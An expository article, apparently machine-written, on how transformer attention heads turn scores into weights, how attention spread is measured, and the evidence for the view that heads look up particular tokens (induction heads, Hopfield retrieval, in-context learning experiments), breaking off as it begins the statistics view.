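# Dense and sparse attention patterns in transformers, and what each implies about what attention computes

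## How an attention head turns scores into weights, and how spread is measured

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers that each layer revises in turn. Most of a layer's operations process each token separately, and attention is the part that moves information between tokens. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, each head assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to each token it can read. These weights make up the head's attention pattern.

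Attention patterns differ a great deal from head to head. A head may put nearly all its weight on one or two tokens, however long the text, which makes its pattern sparse, or it may spread its weight over hundreds of tokens, and over more as the text grows, which makes its pattern dense. Researchers disagree on what each kind of pattern implies about the computation behind it. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a fair amount comes from the arithmetic that produces the weights and from the several ways of counting how many tokens a head uses.

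### What one head computes

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vectors that all layers share, one per token, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as stacking the outputs of all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's output by its block, and summing the products gives exactly the same result, so each head can be studied separately.

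Take one head and one token *i* whose vector $x_i$ the head is about to update. In a model that generates text, the head can read token *i* itself and everything before it. Four learned matrices do the work. $W_Q$ turns $x_i$ into a query $q_i$. For each readable token *j*, $W_K$ turns $x_j$ into a key $k_j$ and $W_V$ turns it into a value vector $v_j$. The head then computes an attention score $s_{ij}$ for each pair, converts the scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$, and averages the value vectors with those weights, after which $W_O$ maps the average back into the residual stream:

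$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in a query. The middle formula is the softmax, which makes each query's weights sum to 1. The head therefore returns a weighted average of value vectors for any attention pattern.

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only in the score and determine how much weight the head gives each token. $W_V$ and $W_O$ appear only in the output and determine what the head carries over from the tokens that receive weight. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation by imagining that a simplified transformer with only attention layers is run twice. The first run records all the attention patterns, and the second holds them fixed. In the second run, the model's output is a linear function of its input tokens, so all of the model's nonlinearity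 comes from computing the patterns.

The separation causes visible errors. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". To do both, a head must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" must promote both "mind" and "bay". It therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

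An experiment on a larger model shows more cleanly that the reading side can fail alone. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". In the heads that carry the name forward, they found that part of the score came from a component of the residual stream that marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed that component from those heads' keys and left the value vectors alone, the name was still available to copy, but the model offered generic aunt names instead. They caution that explaining one score does not explain the weight, because the weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions.

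### From scores to weights

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Dividing one weight by another gives $a_j / a_m = e^{s_j - s_m}$, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Cohen (2026), in *Query-Oblivious Coresets for Softmax Attention*, applies the same fact to the keys. Shifting every key by the same vector multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by a common factor, so the head's output stays the same. The sign of a score therefore has no meaning by itself. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports scores that add up to negative totals in almost every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, while Gemma-2-9B shows a similar progression across its layers with positive totals. The quantity to watch is the score gap, the difference between the highest score in a row and another token's score.

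Every exponential is positive, so no readable token gets a weight of exactly zero, though the weight can be very small. If two tokens' scores differ by 5, one gets about 148 times the weight of the other.

Two example rows, each covering four tokens, show how concentrated or even the weights can be. The peaked row has scores of (5, 0, 0, 0), which give the first token 98.0% of the weight and each of the others 0.7%. The flat row has scores of (0.1, 0, −0.1, 0), which give weights of 27.6%, 24.9%, 22.6% and 24.9%. The head's output is almost exactly the first value vector for the peaked row, and close to the plain average of all four value vectors for the flat row.

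The flat row is flat only because the gaps between its scores are small. Multiplying its scores by 50 gives (5, 0, −5, 0), which puts 98.7% of the weight on the first token. A factor of this kind is called an inverse temperature, a term from statistical physics. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) describes the effect in terms of temperature itself, with the weight spreading over many candidates at a high temperature and gathering on the best at a low one. In the limit of zero temperature, all the weight goes to the top-scoring token, or is split equally among any tokens that tie for the top score. A standard transformer has no separate temperature setting for each head. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that the largest score gap a head can produce depends on the size of its query and key matrices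 and of the vectors they act on. Training therefore has to build sharpness into the matrices themselves.

The flat row has some structure too. When all scores are close together, each weight is approximately

$$a_j \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + s_j - \bar{s}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of tokens and $\bar{s}$ the mean score. The output is then the average of the value vectors plus a small correction that is linear in the scores. For the flat row the correction is roughly 0.025 times the difference between the first and third value vectors. That is small, but a later layer can amplify it, so a nearly uniform pattern can still carry information about which tokens matched the query.

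Linear attention keeps only a term of this linear kind. It drops the softmax and uses the scores themselves as weights, so the flat row yields 0.1 times the first value vector minus 0.1 times the third, with no average underneath. Such weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. Leaving out the constant scaling, the sum can also be regrouped:

$$\sum_j (q \cdot k_j)\, v_j = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^{\top}\Big)\, q$$

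The matrix in brackets has a fixed size, and a model can update it token by token without storing the whole text. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a survey of attention designs, that the matrix may hold some information about every past token, but the model can no longer retrieve any one token separately. Theorists like linear attention because its algebra is much easier, and results about dense patterns often start with it.

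A score gap that gives one token nearly all the weight among four tokens may not do so among thousands. If one token scores 5 and the rest score 0, its weight is 98% among four tokens but 13% among 1,000. Mohsenvand gives the rule of thumb that the winning margin, multiplied by the inverse temperature, must exceed about log *n* for one token to stand out from *n* others. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two Gemma models and recorded the difference between the highest and lowest score in each head. It averaged 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion one. With a difference of 5.7 over 4,000 tokens, no single token can hold more than about 7% of the weight. But the difference varied widely between heads, reaching 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger, and at those values one token can hold nearly all the weight.

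### Four ways to measure spread

No single number captures how widely a row spreads its weight. Researchers mostly use four.

Attention entropy is the Shannon entropy of one query's weights, $H = -\sum_j a_j \log a_j$. It is 0 when one token has all the weight and log *n* when *n* tokens share it equally (*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference*, 2025). Raising the inverse temperature lowers the entropy, and $e^H$ converts it into a number of tokens. Long rows can reach higher entropies than short ones, so *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) divides by log *n* to compare rows of different lengths. The result can mislead, because a head that always spreads its weight evenly over the square root of *n* tokens scores one half at every length, even though the number of tokens it uses grows with *n*.

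The effective number of tokens is $1 / \sum_j a_j^2$, which equals *m* when *m* tokens share the weight equally. Squaring gives large weights more influence, so a long tail of tiny ones has little effect on the result.

Counting the weights above a threshold is the simplest measure and the easiest to get wrong. At a threshold of 25%, the flat row has a count of 1 and looks sparse. Yang and Li (2026) note in *Beyond Sparse Weights* that the count is informative only when the threshold lies between 1/*n*, the weight of each token in a uniform row, and the largest weight in the row. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports entropy alongside a threshold measure, which is a sensible precaution.

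Coverage measures how many tokens, counted from the largest weight down, it takes to reach a set share of the total weight, such as 90%. Researchers who want to discard tokens care most about this measure because it gives the smallest set that keeps the chosen share.

The four measures agree on the peaked and flat rows, but it is easy to build a row on which they disagree. For example, if four of 2,000 tokens have a score of 5 and the other 1,996 have a score of 0, each of the four gets 5.7% of the weight and each of the rest gets about 0.04%. A heat map, the usual way to display attention patterns, shows this row as four bright spots on a dark background, even though the four tokens together hold only 23% of the weight and the other 1,996 hold 77%.

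| Measure | Peaked row (4 tokens) | Flat row (4 tokens) | Bright-spot row (2,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy (natural log) | 0.12 | 1.38 | 6.71 |
| Entropy divided by log *n* | 0.09 | 0.998 | 0.88 |
| Effective number of tokens | 1.04 | 3.98 | 74 |
| Count above 1% | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Coverage at 90% | 1 | 4 | 1,742 |

The bright-spot row uses 4, 74 or 1,742 tokens, depending on the measure, and its entropy corresponds to about 823. The measures can also disagree on rows that aren't contrived. Yang and Li analysed scores drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With a suitable threshold, the number of large weights grows only like log *n*, while reaching 90% coverage takes about 61% of all the tokens. Theorems discussed later describe how fast the gaps must widen down the ranking for coverage to stay small.

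In trained models, the measures usually rise and fall together. *Token Radius Attention for Efficient Video Generation* (2026) found that entropy accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation in the logarithm of coverage in the video model Wan2.2-A14B. *CRISP* (2026), on language models, likewise treats low entropy as a sign that a few tokens suffice. The bright-spot row shows that this relationship is not mathematically guaranteed.

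Averaging over heads can also hide large differences between them. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (2026) plots coverage separately for each full-attention head of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and both the amount of coverage and how fast it grows with the length of the text vary widely. Within a single head, one token can distort the figure. Many heads give much of their weight to the first token of the text, called an attention sink, which contributes little to the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured an average entropy in Llama-3.1-8B of 1.21 with the first token included and 2.61 without it, equivalent to equal weight on about 3 and about 14 tokens. Anyone quoting an entropy for a language model should say whether it includes the first token.

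### Sparse patterns and restricted attention

Many papers with "sparse attention" in the title are about methods that compute or keep only some of the scores between pairs of tokens. Scoring every pair takes much more computation as a text grows, because doubling its length quadruples the number of pairs. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats sparsity as a way to skip operations and speed up a network. Restricted attention is a better name for these methods here, because it leaves "sparse" to describe the weights a head produces when it can read every token.

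A common method keeps only the *k* tokens with the highest scores. *Stratified Sparse Attention* (2026) presents its formula alongside the one for full attention. Both sums in the softmax average run over only the selected tokens, so the other tokens contribute nothing and the selected ones share all the weight. In the bright-spot row, setting *k* = 4 raises each bright token's weight from 5.7% to 25% and removes the 77% that was on other tokens. In the peaked row, setting *k* = 1 changes almost nothing. Experiments are needed to determine how this selection affects a trained language model.

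Tan and colleagues distinguish restrictions on attention by when they are introduced. Designers set some before training, so the model's parameters adapt to them. In Longformer, for example, most tokens attend only to a sliding window of neighbours, while a few special tokens attend to the whole text. Other restrictions come from inspecting a trained model. StreamingLLM keeps a handful of initial tokens and a window of recent ones because the trained heads already gave them more weight. Only this second kind of restriction is justified by an observed attention pattern.

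A head restricted to a window may average evenly over every token in it, while an unrestricted head may put 98% of its weight on one token. The unrestricted head saves no computation, because it has to compute all the scores before the softmax can make most of the weights small. Engineers call its mechanism "dense attention" because it compares every pair of tokens, so a paper can report without contradiction that dense attention produces sparse weights.

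### Three views of what the weights are for

Veličković and colleagues call a function sharp if its output depends on a constant number of its inputs, however many there are. Taking the maximum of a list is sharp, but taking the average isn't, because the average depends on every item.

According to the lookup view, a head finds particular tokens and copies something from them, so weight on other tokens is mostly leakage. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives this view theoretical support, because the transformers it constructs would lose nothing if each query retrieved a single token.

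In the statistics view, a head can compute a property of the whole context, such as an average or a correlation, without any single token being essential. The head computes this property through a dense pattern, whose many small weights matter because of their combined effect.

A third view is that the same attention formula can either look up or average, depending on the structure of the scores, especially how far the highest scores exceed the rest given the number of tokens being scored.

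The three views differ on how to read the bright-spot row. On the lookup view, one would study the four bright tokens and might delete the rest as noise. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) applies similar reasoning to whole heads. It ranks them by entropy and switches off all but those with the lowest, on the grounds that a focused pattern is more informative. On the statistics view, deleting those tokens or heads risks removing the part that matters. On the third view, one can't tell from the row alone which reading is right without knowing how its score gaps change as the text gets longer.

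Training might favour dense or sparse attention, perhaps only for some tasks. Anyone with access to a trained language model's parameters can compute its coverage figures, and researchers can remove the small attention weights and see what the model can no longer do. But even a perfectly measured pattern may not reveal what a head computes, because the pattern leaves out the value vectors.

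## The view that attention looks up particular tokens

On the lookup view, an attention head works like a search, and a sparse pattern means that the search found something. The best evidence is a circuit that researchers can follow token by token, and theorists have also proved that the softmax suits this kind of search. The view is harder to defend for tasks in which a model answers correctly even though the answer isn't in its input.

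### The induction head

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Suppose a model has to predict the next token in "Mrs Dursley was thin. Mrs", where "Dursley" is, for simplicity, one token. Two heads in different layers produce the prediction together.

The earlier head is a previous-token head. At every token, it puts nearly all its attention weight on the token just before and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. After this layer, the vector at "Dursley" holds both the name and a record that "Mrs" came before it.

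The induction head is in a later layer and acts at the second "Mrs". Its $W_Q$ reads the current token, so the query encodes "Mrs". Its $W_K$ reads what the previous-token head wrote to the stream, so the key at "Dursley" also encodes "Mrs". The query and key match, so the score is high and "Dursley" receives nearly all the attention weight. $W_V$ and $W_O$ then copy "Dursley" to the current position and raise its probability as the next token.

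*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that information about the attended token is close to irrelevant to an induction head's attention pattern, because the head matches the current token with the token before the attended one. The circuit therefore works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. In a standard transformer it needs two attention layers, since a key has to reflect both a token and its predecessor.

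A lookup of this kind should produce errors when a repeated word is followed by something new, and it does. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs Potter" appears for the first time after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley". Olsson and colleagues found that models get worse at predicting "Potter" there as induction heads form during training, because they now predict "Dursley". Over the same period, the models get much better at completing "The Dursleys", which does repeat.

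The induction circuit can be built in more than one way. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of a version that uses positions. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one to find the token it should read. In either version, the induction head attends to the same token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines induction heads by their behaviour, because tracing circuits through large models was not feasible. The test input is a sequence of random tokens followed by a repeat of the same sequence. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must make that token more likely. The prefix-matching score is the average share of a head's attention weight that goes to that token, so it directly measures whether the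 pattern is sparse. Three heads examined in a model with 13 billion parameters scored 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94.

### The 2022 case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might go beyond copying repeated strings and carry out most in-context learning, the ability to solve a task from examples or patterns in the input without changing the model's parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Their evidence came from 34 models and more than 50,000 experiments that each removed a single head.

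| Line of evidence | Kind | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear in the same short stretch of training | Correlation | All sizes with more than one layer, up to 13 billion parameters |
| An architecture that makes induction heads easier to build also shifts the gain in in-context learning | Intervention on the design | One and two layers |
| Removing induction heads from a model greatly reduces its in-context learning | Causal | Small models, up to six layers |
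| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Examples | One model with 13 billion parameters |
| The circuit, traced through the parameters, ought to improve later predictions | Mechanistic | Small attention-only models |
| Small and large models look alike on the same measurements | Analogy | All sizes |

If induction heads need two layers only because each key must depend on two tokens, a model that mixes each key with the preceding token's key should be able to form them in one layer. Olsson and colleagues trained such models, letting each head learn the mixing proportion. One-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, acquired it with this change, and two-layer models acquired it earlier in training than usual.

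Only the removal experiments are strictly causal, and they covered only models with up to six layers. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models that also have the usual layers for processing each token separately, Olsson and colleagues rated the causal evidence as strong for "some" of the in-context learning and medium for "most" of it. They ran no removal experiments on their full-scale models, which had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. For those models, their argument rested mainly on timing, and they had only about 15 snapshots of each model's training.

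They acknowledged this, and also that the model might be learning to combine heads across layers in general during that stretch of training. In that case, induction heads would appear alongside other mechanisms that contribute as much or more.

### Attention as an associative memory

Another argument for the lookup view comes from an older model of memory. A Hopfield network, which dates from 1982, stores a set of vectors called patterns and recovers one of them from a noisy or partial copy. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended a recent version of it to continuous vectors. For *N* stored patterns $x_1, \dots, x_N$, a current state $\xi$ and an inverse temperature $\beta$, they defined the energy

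$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{i} e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot \xi} + \frac{1}{2}\,\xi \cdot \xi + \text{constant}$$

The first term is low when the state points strongly towards at least one pattern, and the second stops the state from growing without limit. The network lowers the energy by repeating the update

$$\xi^{\text{new}} = \sum_i p_i\, x_i, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(\beta\, x_1 \cdot \xi,\ \dots,\ \beta\, x_N \cdot \xi)$$

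The numbers $p_i$ are exactly the attention weights when the state is the query, the patterns are the keys and $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d}$. Multiplying the result of the update by a value matrix then gives the output of attention. The Hopfield version derives the value vectors from the keys, whereas a transformer derives them from the tokens through a separate matrix. A Hopfield network can also repeat its update until its state stops changing, but an attention layer applies the update once, so single-step retrieval is the case that matters for transformers.

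How well one step works depends on how distinct the patterns are. Ramsauer and colleagues define the separation of pattern *i* as

$$\Delta_i = x_i \cdot x_i - \max_{j \neq i} x_i \cdot x_j$$

This is the margin by which the pattern matches itself better than it matches any other. Let *M* be the length of the longest pattern. If the query and the point where the network would settle both lie within $1/(2\beta M)$ of $x_i$, one update lands close to the pattern:

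$$\|\xi^{\text{new}} - x_i\| \le 2e\,(N-1)\,M\, e^{-\beta \Delta_i}$$

The error bound falls exponentially as the product of inverse temperature and separation increases, but grows only linearly with the number of patterns. The table below gives values for 1,000 patterns. Its last column shows the weight on the correct pattern when the query equals that pattern and every other pattern scores lower by exactly the separation.

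| $\beta\Delta_i$ | Bound on the error | Weight on the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 *M* | 13% |
| 10 | 0.25 *M* | 95.7% |
| 15 | 0.0017 *M* | 99.97% |

The first bound is useless, since two vectors of length *M* can never be more than 2*M* apart, and the retrieval does fail in this example. To guarantee an error below 1% of *M*, the product has to reach about 13.2. Increasing the number of tokens a thousandfold, to a million, raises the required product by only about 7, to 20.1.

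Real heads sometimes reach such values. Over the 4,000 tokens that Veličković and colleagues gave the two Gemma models, the 1% guarantee requires a product of about 14.6. The average range of scores in a head was far smaller, though the widest ranges reached 14.6 in both models. But the range is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and the second-highest score may be much closer to the highest.

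The condition on the query is strict. If all the patterns have length *M* and are at right angles to each other, a product of 13.2 requires the query to start within about 0.04*M* of its target. Ramsauer and colleagues also prove a more general bound that allows the query to start farther away, but a query a quarter of *M* away needs an inverse temperature nearly twice as high for the same 1%.

They also prove that the number of random patterns a network can store grows exponentially with the dimension, but the guarantee starts small. With the constants they work out, the formula guarantees about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and about 11 in 75.

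The equivalence only partly supports the lookup view, because the same update can also settle on an average of all patterns, when none stands out, or on an average of a group of similar patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues examined heads in trained transformers and found that they mostly averaged over everything in the first layers and over subsets in higher layers. The theorem gives the conditions under which a softmax retrieves a single vector, but we have to check a head's scores to know whether it meets them.

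### A task with one relevant token

If softmax attention is good at lookup, it should be provably better than simpler forms of attention on some tasks. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) built such a task in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, which they call single-location regression. The input is a sequence of *L* tokens, each a random vector, and the answer depends on just one of them. The relevant token's position changes between examples, so the model has to find it before using it.

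The task has two hidden directions, $k^*$ and $v^*$. The direction $k^*$ marks the relevant token, and the answer is that token's component along $v^*$. In one variant, the relevant token is shifted along $k^*$ by an amount that depends on the signal strength. In the other, where the signal is at its strongest, the relevant token is the one with the largest component along $k^*$. The attention head learns one vector for scoring tokens and another for reading them. It has no learned query because the question is the same in every example.

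Softmax attention can solve this task as well as anything can. Its error reaches the Bayes risk, the lowest average squared error available even to someone who knows both hidden directions. The reason is quite neat. Someone who knew the directions but not the position would work out the probability that each token is the relevant one, then average the tokens' candidate answers with those probabilities. Write $\chi_\ell$ for token $\ell$'s component along $k^*$. In both variants, Bayes' rule gives

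$$\frac{P(\text{token } \ell \text{ is relevant})}{P(\text{token } m \text{ is relevant})} = e^{c\,(\chi_\ell - \chi_m)}$$

for a constant *c* set by the signal strength. Probabilities with these ratios are a softmax of $c\chi$. A head that learns $c\,k^*$ for scoring and $v^*$ for reading therefore computes the best possible prediction, and its attention weights are the probabilities of where the relevant token is.

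This also means that a perfect lookup head can have a dense pattern. The probabilities concentrate on one token when the signal is strong, but with no signal every token is equally likely, so the best available pattern is uniform.

Linear attention fails because its weights grow too slowly with the scores. Duranthon and colleagues give it weights of $1 + \chi_\ell$, the straight-line approximation to the exponential. In the variant that selects the largest component, the top score among *L* random tokens grows only like the square root of log *L*, while noise from the other tokens accumulates. A model that always answers zero has an error of 1. Their formula gives linear attention an error of 0.34 for two tokens, 0.66 for ten, 0.93 for a hundred and 0.99 for a thousand, while softmax attention has zero error at every length.

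Normalisation matters too, because sequences can vary in length. Suppose there is no signal and sequences have one, two or three tokens with equal probability. Softmax attention adjusts its average to each length and gets an error of 0.39, whereas linear attention has to use the same scaling for every length and gets 0.50. If every sequence had two tokens, both would get 0.50. Duranthon and colleagues also tried two other functions in place of the softmax, one normalised and one not, and both performed between softmax and linear attention on the full task.

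These results assume unlimited data. When the number of examples is proportional to the dimension, softmax attention no longer reaches the best achievable error, though the gap closes as the amount of data grows. It still beat linear attention in every setting tested, with sequences of three tokens. The formulas for limited data come from the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. They closely matched numerical training from random starting points.

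This isn't evidence that heads in language models do lookup, because Duranthon and colleagues analysed a single head on a task in which exactly one token matters, and didn't measure patterns in a language model. To connect the theory to practice, they cite a 2024 comparison by Shen and colleagues of language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Some used softmax attention and others used replacements that need less computation. The replacements did about as well on general language tests but consistently worse at retrieving facts from the input. Softmax attention therefore seems to be worth the extra computation for lookup, even if lookup is only part of what it does.

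### How much one token per query can compute

A stronger version of the lookup view would be that reading one token at a time is enough for any computation. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* comes close to proving this. It constructs transformers that simulate Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing out one token for each step of the machine plus some bookkeeping. The heads in these constructions would work just as well if they read a single token, because either one token has the top score or all the tokens that tie for it carry the same value vector.

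The constructions start with heads that put all their weight on the highest-scoring tokens, and converting these heads to softmax attention introduces an error. If the top score exceeds the next distinct score by a gap *g*, the total difference between the two sets of weights is at most $2n\,e^{-g}$ over *n* tokens. By this bound, keeping the difference below 1% for 1,000 tokens requires a gap of about 12.2, close to the figure from the Hopfield bound. Earlier constructions had gaps that shrank as the text grew, so they would have needed unrealistically large parameters. The new ones keep their gaps wide by storing only the values −1, 0 and 1 in the residual stream.

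Earlier constructions find the simulated machine's position on its tape by averaging over all previous tokens, which takes only one layer. The new construction doesn't average. It adds up the machine's latest moves one layer at a time, so the model needs more layers as the allowed running time grows. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) reviews earlier proofs that a transformer of fixed depth whose heads each read a single token cannot compute parity, which means telling whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Variants that can average over tied tokens are more powerful. Reading one token per query is enough only if the model can add layers or write down intermediate steps.

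None of this shows what trained models do. A construction proves that suitable parameters exist, but gradient descent may never find them. The 2026 work acknowledges this, citing simple automata, which transformers can represent but have trouble learning. Its experiments measure how accurately small trained transformers solve Sudokus, not whether they read one token per query.

### Learning from examples without copying the answer

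The most direct objection to Olsson and colleagues is that in-context learning includes tasks whose answers no head can copy from the prompt. For example, the right continuation of "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" is "Cairo", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Researchers call such tasks abstractive, and call a task extractive if the answer is somewhere in the input.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, asked whether a model can learn abstractive tasks without much practice at copying. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with a scheme they called HAPAX. HAPAX excludes prediction errors from training on any token that an induction head could have predicted because it completes a pair already seen in the same context. This applied to 31.7% of the tokens, which the model still read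 as input.

The HAPAX model was much worse at copying than the normal model. On random sequences that repeat, its final accuracy was 66% below the normal model's. A control run showed that leaving out tokens is not harmful in itself. After 5,000 training steps, accuracy on random repetition was 93.7% for the normal model, 93.5% for a model that ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, and 13.3% for HAPAX.

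HAPAX was still capable of abstractive learning. Over 34 tasks with five examples in each prompt, its average accuracy was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. Some of the normal model's score came from copying, because when a task has few possible answers, the right one is often among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues excluded examples that contained the right answer, the normal model fell to 15.1% and HAPAX reached 22.1%. HAPAX was then better on 26 of the 28 tasks with a statistically significant difference, up from 13 of 22. The effect was largest on three tasks with whole sentences as inputs, where the normal model dropped from 39.2% to 4.7%.

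Şahin and colleagues also re-examined the older measure of in-context learning, which is how much prediction improves between the 50th and the 500th token. The normal model shows the familiar sudden jump. On texts where copying cannot predict either token, the jump disappears and the two models do about equally well. So the measure that Olsson and colleagues used mostly tracks copying, which helps explain why copying heads accounted for most of it.

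The experiment's accuracies are low, and the main comparison uses one random seed, although two further runs and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave results in the same direction. HAPAX also didn't eliminate induction heads. On the project's updated web page, Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) report that 12 of the normal model's 128 heads at some point had a sparse pattern, with more than 80% of their weight on the matching token, while only one did under HAPAX. Of the ten heads that matched best in the final HAPAX model, six made the correct token less likely. Another kind of head, the function-vector head, also developed under HAPAX and causally affected performance on the abstractive tasks. The matching score doesn't show whether these heads' attention was sparse or dense, because it only measures weight on the token that copying would need.

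In *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that help a model answer when there is nothing to copy. They observe that a question without examples is ambiguous. Given "Donald Trump, label:", a model may answer "President" when the user wanted "Male". They argue that the model's vector for the question contains information relevant to many tasks, and that examples help by removing the information irrelevant to the current task.

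To test this, they trained a filter that keeps only a few directions of that vector. With no examples in the prompt, the filter alone raised accuracy from near zero to a high level. They found that ordinary prompts with examples push the vector towards the same few directions. The attention heads that cause this shift, which they call denoising heads, are largely separate from induction heads. Accuracy fell substantially when they switched these heads off, and it fell almost to zero when the correct label was also missing from the examples.

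Denoising heads are a problem for any account based only on copying. They are less clearly a problem for sparse attention, because Cho and colleagues identify them by how the model's internal vectors change when the heads are removed, not by how widely the heads spread their attention weight. A denoising head could read one well-chosen token or average over all the examples.

The same uncertainty applies to an experiment with individual positions. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, gave Llama-3.2-3B prompts with five examples of a task, such as writing a word twice. They then replaced some of the model's internal vectors with ones from prompts for another task, such as writing a word in capitals, and checked whether the model switched tasks. Replacing the vector at a single position never made the model switch, at any of the 28 layers. Replacing the vectors at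 all the example answers in layer 8 made it switch in 94% of trials for this pair of tasks.

Success depended on replacing nearly all the answer tokens. Over three pairs of tasks that transferred well, replacing 7 of the roughly 19 answer tokens worked 1% of the time, replacing 10 worked 10% of the time, and replacing all of them worked 90% of the time. Most pairs did not transfer at all, and the average success rate over all 56 pairs was 16.7%. Cheng and Zhang also added noise at the last token of the examples and at the start of the new question. The first did no damage in any layer, while the second did a great deal in the first half of the network. They conclude that no single position among the examples is necessary. The replacement results fit this conclusion, but it is broader than the evidence because the noise test covers only one position among the examples.

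They measured attention only in total. In layer 8, averaged over all heads, the first token of the new question gave 38% of its attention to the example answers and 12% to the example inputs. Those totals would be the same whether each head focused on one answer, with different heads focusing on different answers, or every head averaged over all the answers.

### How defenders of lookup can answer

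The hypothesis Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 offers a partial answer, because it also covers heads that find something similar to the current token, in some abstract sense, and predict something similar to what followed it. One head they examined copies random strings and also follows a sentence through English, French and German, attending each time to the word whose meaning should come next. HAPAX mainly discourages exact repetition, so this fuzzier search could survive it. Şahin and colleagues partly tested this with a stricter version that also left out tokens with similar vectors, 52.5% of the total. The resulting model beat the normal one on 16 of 26 tasks when the examples excluded the answer, but on only 7 of 24 when they did not. The researchers caution that the stricter version also removes training signal unrelated to copying.

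A defender of this view can also distinguish what a head looks up from what the model outputs. To continue "Egypt:" with "Cairo", a head might fetch the information that the task is about capitals from an earlier example, and later layers could supply the city from the model's parameters. This would still count as lookup, even though the answer isn't in the prompt. No single position would be necessary, because any of the five examples could supply the same information if another were damaged. Cheng and Zhang's results fit this reading reasonably well, except that if the head did a single sharp lookup, the model should have switched tasks more often than it did when they replaced about half of the answer tokens.

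A broader definition of lookup predicts less, but it still implies that a head searching for one good example should keep nearly all its weight on a few tokens as the number of examples grows. None of the three critical studies checked this for the heads that matter in abstractive tasks. The defenders' best example is also ambiguous. Olsson and colleagues gave one head lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the digit depends on whether the first word names a month or a colour and whether the second names an animal or a fruit. The head put about 65% of its weight on earlier lines of the right category. There were usually several such lines, so it may have been [averaging over a group of matches](#) rather than looking up one.

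## The view that attention computes statistics over the whole context

On the statistics view, attention always computes an average, and a lookup is the special case in which one token dominates that average. A head that weights all tokens equally computes the simplest average.

### What a plain average can carry

If a head's query matrix is zero, every score is 0 and each of the *n* tokens it can read gets a weight of 1/*n*. The head averages the value vectors and applies $W_O$ to the mean, $\bar v$. What the mean measures depends on the value vectors. If every token has a direction of its own, the mean gives each token's frequency. For "a a b a", it holds 0.75 in the direction for "a" and 0.25 in the direction for "b". If the value is +1 for a one and −1 for a zero, the sign of the mean shows which is more common. If some component is large for words like "simmer" and "teaspoon", its mean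 indicates whether the text is a recipe.

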